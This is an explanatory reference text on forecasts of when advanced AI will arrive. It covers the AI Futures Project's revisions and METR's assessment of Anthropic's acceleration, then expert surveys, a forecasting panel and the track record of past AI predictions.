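The earliest entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Lifland later guessed that this meant a median of around 2070. The milestones also change between entries. The point of no return, after which people cannot change the outcome, could come before AGI, so Kokotajlo's dates may have moved by less than 20 years during 2020.

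Kokotajlo's 2026 dates also can't be compared directly, because his January median of December 2030 is for TED-AI and his November median of 2027 is for a SAR. In April, his median for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029. In November the forecasters gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the most confident forecaster's median is in 2027 and the least confident's is later.

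### New evidence, corrected models and private information

Kokotajlo's early revisions are hard to explain. In 2022, his median forecast fell from 2029 to 2027. He joined OpenAI that year, so private information may have contributed, but Lifland records no reason for the change.

Lifland's first date was much later because he thought people who work on AI safety tend to expect AGI soon, so he discounted their dates. In July 2022 he moved his date from 2060 to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge. He no longer remembers exactly why he later changed it to 2038 and then 2035. He thinks faster progress probably explains the first of these changes, and that the second came partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Spending time with them is a weak reason to change a forecast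 unless they had arguments or evidence that he lacked.

By the end of 2024, Lifland had moved his date earlier, to 2032, because of an early version of the timelines model and better RE-Bench scores than he expected. He then moved it to 2031 because of the two methods published with AI 2027. Kokotajlo, meanwhile, was moving his date later. In February 2025 he went from 2027 to 2028, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him, though he suspected that it did so because of recent events such as the "pretraining slowdown", when companies seemed to gain less from training ever larger models. He moved to the end of 2029 that August, around the time he discussed timelines with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In November he gave 2030 and said that events were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027.

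Lifland moved his AGI forecast to 2033 in July 2025 because of corrections to the timelines model and what he called "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the new model. He expected AGI later mainly because he had found mistakes in his own work, so the later dates don't mean that AI has slowed down.

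Lifland also used his judgement to move the new model's date for the AC a year and a half later and its date for TED-AI a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. The model leaves out AI's help with designing hardware and automating the wider economy. His adjustments shortened the gap between the two milestones from more than five years to about two and a half.

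The April 2026 revision depended more on new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to a newer version of METR's tests and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months each, they account for a little over six months, or roughly a third of the total change in his AC date. Nobody had measured how close Opus 4.6 was to an AC when he made this change.

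Private information played a smaller part in April. Researchers at AI companies kept telling the forecasters, publicly and privately, that AI would soon automate AI research. The forecasters gave this a little weight, because many other researchers expected it to take longer. In August Kokotajlo also used a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI was making AI researchers' labour 1.7 times as productive.

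August's dates changed because the team added the uplift and revenue methods, found that events were closer to AI 2027's pace, and stated explicitly that the forecasts assumed the fastest feasible progress. Separately, the team changed the model to allow for the time companies need to train a new AI before they benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The November 2026 update

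Lifland and five colleagues published their next revision on 10 November, five days after METR's report. All six thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed AI development, so their medians are in that year. They released the post quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

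Besides running their full model again, Lifland and colleagues used five simpler methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
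| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |

The fourth method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier, so that the whole speedup has happened since. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can keep accelerating AI progress without more chips.

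Some of these methods are cautious in one respect. The straight line for research taste, for example, assumes AI won't speed up research any further, although each improvement could help researchers make the next one sooner. But most of the methods extrapolate from a short period of unusually fast progress, much of it at one company. If Anthropic's recent pace was partly temporary, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The uplift methods also rely on the staff estimates that METR treated as very weak evidence.

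A median in 2027 therefore depends heavily on believing that Anthropic's progress had sped up as much as METR thought and that it would stay that fast for another year.

### What METR saw, and what outsiders can check

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their description of what Anthropic gave them, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

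METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still give its broad conclusions and disclose whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

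Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that details of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic still decided what outsiders could read about its progress while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work. However, AI companies give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

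The redactions matter most for the belief that fast progress will continue. METR saw no sign that computing power, data or a lack of better algorithms would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so readers can't check METR's reasoning.

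Readers can examine part of the evidence for the speedup, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Infobae, METR warned that its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration in these scores could be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the rate METR measured for the earlier period, the acceleration was 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. But METR could have underestimated the acceleration if automation is starting to speed up research further.

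In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and suggested another explanation. Anthropic's Mythos models may have brought a one-off jump, after which progress continued at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This fitted the scores quite well, though dprkay agreed with METR that a jump alone did not fit them.

If so, part of the past year's gain won't repeat. If METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration also applies to dprkay's figure, AI is making progress about 1.5 times as fast (1.63^0.8). That is close to the 1.45 that AI 2027 implies for the end of 2026, so events would be roughly on the scenario's schedule instead of five months ahead. The chart has so few models that choosing between one bend in the line and a jump followed by a smaller bend is partly a matter of judgement.

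Naam has a more fundamental objection to the update, because he thinks forecasters should rely on data about real work inside AI companies instead of benchmarks. But his data include little or nothing from Anthropic, the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration.

Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding but thinks some people are overreacting to it. He writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

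He also thinks that many of those who changed their dates in November should have done so months earlier. Some of the evidence was public before they made the change. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, and a later document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Their August forecast is easier to defend. Anthropic released a public risk report that month, and METR's review concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

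### What coherent revision requires

A forecaster can have good reason to change her forecast often, since she should update it when she learns something. But her expected change should always be zero, meaning that she shouldn't expect new information to raise or lower her forecast on average. If she expects next month's news to raise her probability from 40% to 50%, she already has a reason to say 50%.

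Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a SAR will arrive by the end of 2027 and is waiting for a report. Good news would raise her probability to 60%, and bad news would lower it to 20%. She is coherent only if she thinks both results are equally likely, because otherwise the average of her possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, would not be 40%.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test of how much beliefs move. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the expected squared change in probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If *p* is her current probability and *q* her next one, then

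E[(*q* − *p*)²] = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)]

where E means the average over everything she might learn. Both sides come to E[*q*²] − *p*² because the average of *q* is *p*. In the example, either result changes her probability by 0.2, so the squared change is 0.04. Her uncertainty is 0.24 now, and after the report it will be either 0.24 or 0.16, for an average of 0.20. This is an expected fall of 0.04, as it should be.

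A forecaster's uncertainty about a question falls to zero by the time it resolves, because the event has then either happened or not. The squared changes in her forecast should therefore add up, on average, to her initial uncertainty. If the total is usually larger, she is overreacting to news or changing her mind for no good reason. If it is usually smaller, she probably started with too little confidence or is updating too slowly.

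Here is an invented forecaster's probability that a SAR will arrive by the end of 2027:

| Month | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 40% | | 0.2400 |
| December 2025 | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 |
| April 2026 | 30% | 0.0100 | 0.2100 |
| August 2026 | 35% | 0.0025 | 0.2275 |
| November 2026 | 60% | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |
| **Total change** | | **0.1150** | **0** |

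She could have been coherent even though she has moved a lot without becoming any less uncertain. Each of her four moves could have been a response to news that was equally likely to push her just as far the other way. In that case, she happened to receive bad news once and good news three times.

If a SAR arrives in 2027 and she makes no more revisions before then, the last step from 60% to 100% adds 0.16, for a total of 0.275. If none arrives, the step from 60% to zero adds 0.36, for a total of 0.475. A coherent forecaster who started at 40% would have an average total of 0.24.

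A coherent forecaster could plausibly produce totals like these. Suppose she starts at 40% and moves up or down 10 points at a time, with equal chances, until she reaches 0% or 100%. Her total would average 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so 0.275 would be ordinary and even 0.475 would be only 1.2 standard deviations above average. Showing with reasonable confidence that somebody typically moves 50% too much would take about a dozen unrelated questions. Forecasts for an AC, a SAR and TED-AI don't count as three unrelated questions, because they all change in response to the same news.

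Medians are even harder to judge, because the rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. A coherent forecaster's median can drift later in a predictable way. The hypothetical forecast from January 2026 in the first part of this reference had a median early in 2030. If two years pass without the milestone or any other news, the forecaster should remove the probability she gave to 2026 and 2027 and rescale the rest. Half of the remaining 77% falls before about spring 2032. Her median has moved about two years later only because the milestone didn't arrive in those two years, which she had thought was the more likely outcome.

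Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to late 2030 during 2025, which is much too large a shift for this effect alone to explain. We can't tell from his medians alone whether he overreacted. To test that, we would need the probability he gave at each revision of reaching the same milestone by the same date, as well as similar records from many other questions.

If forecasters could have predicted in October that METR's report would make them more confident about 2027, they should have revised their forecasts then. This is Mowshowitz's complaint about late revisions, and it doesn't require adding up squared changes. Whether it applies to the AI Futures Project depends on how surprising the report was given what was already public. We can't tell from the project's August model, because it came before Anthropic's latest estimates.

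### Forecasting the fastest feasible pace

A forecast date can also move because the question changes. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project said its all-things-considered forecasts were about "what will happen in the world", but in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made them conditional on the fastest feasible pace. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a slowdown would give an earlier date under the new condition, even without any news about AI.

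Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down are useful for people deciding whether to do so, who need to know what would happen if they didn't. They can't learn this from a forecast that already includes their decision. The assumption also lets forecasters who disagree about politics compare their views of the technology.

Suppose someone thinks a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one, and gives a slowdown a 30% chance. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. If a slowdown happens and no SAR arrives in time, the 45% forecast gets a Brier penalty of about 0.2. But the 60% forecast can't be scored, and neither could a forecast of 5% or 95% in its place, because nobody will know what would have happened without a slowdown.

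The November update assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a slightly looser condition, since companies could slow down a little without breaking it. Forecasters may later disagree about what counts as substantial. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. If they delay their work by three months and a SAR arrives in February 2028, some people will say the forecast was wrong, and others will say it would have been right without the delay.

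Even the forecasts that people can score may give a misleading record, because a slowdown is more likely when AI is improving alarmingly fast. Suppose 2027 could go 100 equally likely ways, 60 of which would lead to a SAR at full speed. Governments become alarmed and stop development in time in 30 of those 60, but do nothing in the 40 where AI improves more slowly. That leaves 70 cases without a slowdown, and a SAR arrives in 30 of them, or 43%. A forecaster who said 60% will look overconfident even though she was right about the technology.

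Lifland and colleagues want this kind of slowdown. Their November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies take this advice, nobody will be able to score the main forecast. The forecasters could reduce this problem by also publishing, with each date, a definition of a substantial slowdown, the probability of one, and an overall forecast that can be scored whether or not one happens.

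## What do surveys of AI experts tell us?

The six forecasters behind the November dates work together and study AI timelines closely. Most AI researchers don't study timelines closely, and they give much later dates in surveys. In the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, they gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better than people by 2042. But they answered in December 2024, before *AI 2027* came out, and a differently worded question in the same survey produced a date of 2098.

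### From questionnaires to one date

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals to its surveys, whether or not they have forecasting experience. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The next round expanded the list to six venues.

The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the latest round of the AI Impacts survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents, and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

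The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when this will be possible, not when companies will replace workers, and they assume that science continues without a major disruption.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. To turn these answers into one curve, analysts fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's three points, then combine everybody's distributions. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

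For the first step, AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which begin at the present and have a long tail to the right. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points. It also implies that HLMI will eventually arrive, with 100% probability, so it can't represent the view of a researcher who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

For the second step, AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year. Here are three invented researchers:

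| HLMI by | Ana | Boris | Chen | Average | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 70% | 50% | 3% | 41% | 50% |
| 2050 | 85% | 70% | 10% | 55% | 70% |
| 2060 | 92% | 80% | 14% | 62% | 80% |

The average reaches 50% in about 2046. If AI Impacts took the middle answer for each year instead, which is also a valid method, the date would be 2040, because Chen's extreme doubts would count no more than mild ones.

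These are the 50% dates from each round. The last column is for a second milestone, the full automation of labour, which is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

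(AI Impacts used 2060 for the 2022 round when it later compared it with 2023.)

The HLMI date barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved more than a decade earlier in about one year. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two rounds. The wider list of venues might also have made some difference, since it slightly changed the population surveyed. In the latest round, the date was another five years earlier.

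None of the respondents had seen the evidence that persuaded the AI Futures Project in 2026. Their answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published the 2042 date. They reflect what researchers thought before METR published its work on time horizons, and should not be read as a reply to METR's report on Anthropic.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts tests its questions by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two versions of its timing questions. People supplied either the year for a given probability (the fixed-probabilities version) or the probability for a given year (the fixed-years version).

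Respondents' answers consistently imply later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when they are asked how likely it is within a fixed number of years than when they are asked when it will reach a fixed probability. If their opinions were settled, both questions would produce the same forecast. In 2016, people asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years, while people asked for the chance that it would exist in 40 years gave a median of 30%. AI Impacts puts both kinds of answer into its combined curve, so the published date is a compromise between them and would change if the survey used only one version of the question.

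The choice of milestone matters far more. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round, the combined forecasts were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

These forecasts contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation must therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Yet for 2047, the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance and full automation a much lower one. People's preference for dealing with a human in some jobs can't explain the difference, because both questions included an instruction to ignore that kind of advantage.

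AI Impacts asked one group about tasks and another about occupations, so no one necessarily held both views. But it assigned people to the groups at random, and the 69-year gap is much too large to come from differences between them. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 round "a very large survey full of contradictions", and the gap was one of his main criticisms.

AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though definitions and framing probably contribute. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Respondents estimated when machines could do several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date for full automation. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may be slower to accept that machines will do everything. The phrase "every task" is more abstract and doesn't bring a difficult case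 to mind.

If so, many researchers have no date in mind before the survey. They work one out when asked, and the question affects which difficulties they consider. Individuals also disagree widely, as AI Impacts emphasized in its summary of the 2023 results. So 2042 shouldn't be read as a date the field has examined and accepted.

The direction of change is more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept the questions nearly identical, so any bias from the wording should affect every round in roughly the same way. In both rounds since 2022, the forecast dates for both milestones have moved earlier, HLMI by about 17 years in total and full automation by 66. Before that, the HLMI date got slightly earlier while the full-automation date got about 25 years later, which suggests that the full-automation date is particularly unstable.

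### Predictions for narrower tasks

The surveys also ask about tasks that AI could do long before HLMI, and some of the dates from 2016 have now passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that round, gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could do this reasonably well at the end of 2022, so the prediction was three or four years too late. Respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots couldn't do this by then. Both results match the pattern in Kokotajlo's forecasts, where software advanced roughly on time or early and physical tasks took longer.

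Researchers have also changed their forecasts for tasks whose predicted dates haven't arrived. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling book by 2049. By the 2023 survey that date had moved about two decades earlier, to before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

In the 2023 round, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of research tasks that take people two to four hours, so they can presumably fine-tune a small model. But an event should happen before its 50% date about half the time, so one early success doesn't show that the date was badly chosen.

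A list of early successes can be misleading, so a fair test of forecasts has to include every task whose forecast date has passed, whether or not AI has done it. Suppose researchers give each of 20 tasks a 50% chance that AI will do it by 2028, and they are perfectly calibrated. By the end of 2026, AI might have done seven of them. All seven would be early, and none of the other 13 could be late yet, so someone who counted only the completed tasks would conclude that researchers always underestimate AI.

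The mathematics predictions may nevertheless have been much too cautious. VentureBeat lists the 2023 estimates as 22 years (2045) for proving theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal and 27 years (2050) for solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey by young mathematicians, mentions the announcement as an example of AI improving at proofs faster than most of them were prepared for. If the solution is correct, it came 24 years before the survey's 50% date. But the announcement doesn't establish that the proof is correct, and the Millennium Prize requires publication and two years of acceptance by mathematicians.

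A miss of 24 years would show that researchers can be very wrong about a large intellectual task even when asked directly. But the HLMI date wouldn't necessarily be wrong by the same amount. Proofs are unusually well suited to AI because a computer can often check them, while HLMI includes every physical task and every task where success is hard to judge.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

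The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics.

The panel answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must:

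- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against how people performed in 2025;
- do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047.

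These years are easy to misquote because they apply only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives the overall chances:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the experts' overall 50% date is around 2057, not 2050. This is approximate, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

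The question is also about when the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which might be some time after it does. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. The definition is somewhat unclear too. A footnote describes AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires better performance than the 90th percentile, but not success in every occupation.

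Asking people to predict one another's opinions had already caused a mistake in the panel's first report. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI in 2030 as the best match, but the report presented these shares as the probabilities of those outcomes. If everybody were sure that a quarter of the panel would choose the fastest description, the expected share would be 25%, but the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. After criticism from readers, including titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording. The AGI question avoids this problem because panelists give a probability directly.

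The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample each time, but the institute returns to the same people, so it can measure whether they change their minds. It asked them twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters.

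The panel and the AI Futures Project are much further apart. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel gave its version of AGI, a broadly similar milestone, about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they had read METR's report, which came out six months after the panel answered. But those differences would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap between the two forecasts.

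### Does it help to know about AI?

AI researchers know what current methods can do and where they fail, but this doesn't make them good at predicting dates decades away. Nobody has seen the results of enough of their own twenty-year forecasts to learn from the mistakes. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", which reports the 2023 survey, warns that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". The 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions is good evidence for that warning.

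Academic habits may also affect the answers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that academic AI researchers became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", when failed promises damaged the field's reputation, and came to prefer rigorous results to predictions. This helps protect a science from hype, but it could make researchers reluctant to forecast rapid change even when there is evidence for it. The paper also says it is now very hard to find a specific task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon.

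The best superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of tournaments, but most of the questions were about political events in the next year or so. Good judgement about an election may not carry over to a technology that nobody has built. The superforecasters' AGI date was only three years earlier than the experts'. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but superforecasters read what experts write, so it isn't independent confirmation. By May, AI had also nearly reached the time horizons that both groups forecast for the end of 2026.

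Self-selected forecasters have the opposite problem, because people who already think that AI will soon transform the world are more likely to spend years modeling when it will happen. They also tend to know each other. Mother Jones describes the most alarmed part of the AI safety community as a small world, and notes that two of the people it quotes, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Lifland himself used to discount the dates of people who worked on AI safety for this reason. A broad survey includes many people with no particular commitment to short timelines.

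However, inviting many researchers doesn't guarantee representative answers. One reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% of those invited to the 2023 round had responded. The reader suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have given different answers. In the latest round, the response rate was only 10%. If respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and the other 90% of those invited would have said 35%, the average for the whole group would be 36.5% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 35).

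AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This comparison is useful, but it covers only characteristics that AI Impacts could find out about people who didn't answer, and it can't directly show what those people think about AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate the method.

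Another bias probably makes the survey dates later than those the field as a whole would give. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses to find respondents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Company researchers may know more, since they use models that outsiders haven't seen, but they may also have absorbed their employers' optimism.

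Including more company researchers would change the result less than one might expect. Suppose they put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 80%, everyone else puts it at 48%, and company researchers' share of the sample rises from 5% to 20%. The average would rise from about 50% to 54%. A survey that counts everybody equally can't produce a date like 2027 unless a large part of the field believes it. If a few people at the companies do know something important, their answers will barely affect the average.

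For this reason, the surveys are weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's dates. They show that the dates are unusual, but don't identify a mistake in the reasoning behind them. Critics can examine a model's assumptions, as titotal did, but they can't do the same with a median of 1,580 answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more useful in this respect because its members also give written reasons.

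A recent poll suggests that opinion may have moved a long way since December 2024, but it is too small to establish that. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, which is easier to meet than the definition of HLMI. However, 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of respondents must have been in both this group and the 66% who said AGI already existed or would within five years.

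## How have other forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Most of the dates in the expert surveys are still in the future, but people have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, so many older dates have passed. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by about 2000, computers would fool a judge 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. He was probably about 25 years too early.

### Predictions made before 2021

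Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed.

Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every prediction that it would arrive by then was bound to be wrong. These failures show that some people expected it too soon, but they are weak evidence about predictions for 2030 or 2060.

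About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictors were making the same mistakes. They also tested the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

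The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts predicted no differently from anybody else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority, which led them to count Ray Kurzweil and several others as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

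In Armstrong's comparison of four groups, 54% of researchers working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everybody else. He warned that the data were very sparse, but it would be unsurprising if the people who chose to work on AGI expected it soonest. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that nearly half of the 60 people surveyed at an AGI conference in 2011 expected AGI before 2030. At another conference that year, with a broader group of participants, the median forecast was 2050.

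Published predictions also leave out most people who don't expect human-level AI soon. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most thought human-level AI would take until at least the 2010s. They were right, but Armstrong and Sotala's list counts the whole survey as one prediction.

### Were the good ones skilled or lucky?

A few old predictions look impressive now that many people expect AGI around 2030. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to match this by 2010 and personal computers by 2030, with humanlike intelligence to follow. Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by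 2028 and 90% by 2050.

With so many predictions, some were bound to look good. If 95 dates were spread evenly over a century, nine or ten would fall within five years of the right answer, whatever it was. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the real predictions differ by about a century, so many must be wrong, though together they could still be informative.

The forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg shouldn't count as three separate successes, because all of them relied heavily on the falling price of computing power, and Legg has said that one of Kurzweil's books influenced him. They deserve credit for taking that trend seriously, since cheap computing power did turn out to matter enormously. But Armstrong and Sotala point out that such a prediction only works if AI needs no new insights, and that predictors often don't address this. Supercomputers passed Moravec's original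 estimate of 10 trillion calculations a second in the early 2000s, and nobody knew how to make them think like people. By then he had raised his estimate tenfold and argued that researchers would need *cheap* machines with that much power, which he expected in the 2020s.

Legg's forecast is the most impressive of the three because he gave probabilities and kept the same median, but it has changed more than it seems to have. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying in 2025 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the next three years. His 2011 numbers imply a chance of very roughly 38% that it would arrive by 2025. Since it didn't, they leave only about a 19% chance (12/62) that it would arrive by 2028. To still give 50% for 2028, Legg must have thought that events since 2011 were strong evidence for an early date.

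Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was much more explicit about its reasoning. Cotra, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain, a childhood's worth of learning and all of evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

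It is too early to score either date, but people can check parts of Cotra's model, such as its assumptions about spending and algorithms. The AI Futures Project's models have the same basic structure. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from case studies that models generally do better than expert judgement. That is a reason to prefer Cotra's approach to a date given without a model, although the comparisons in her model also require a lot of judgement.

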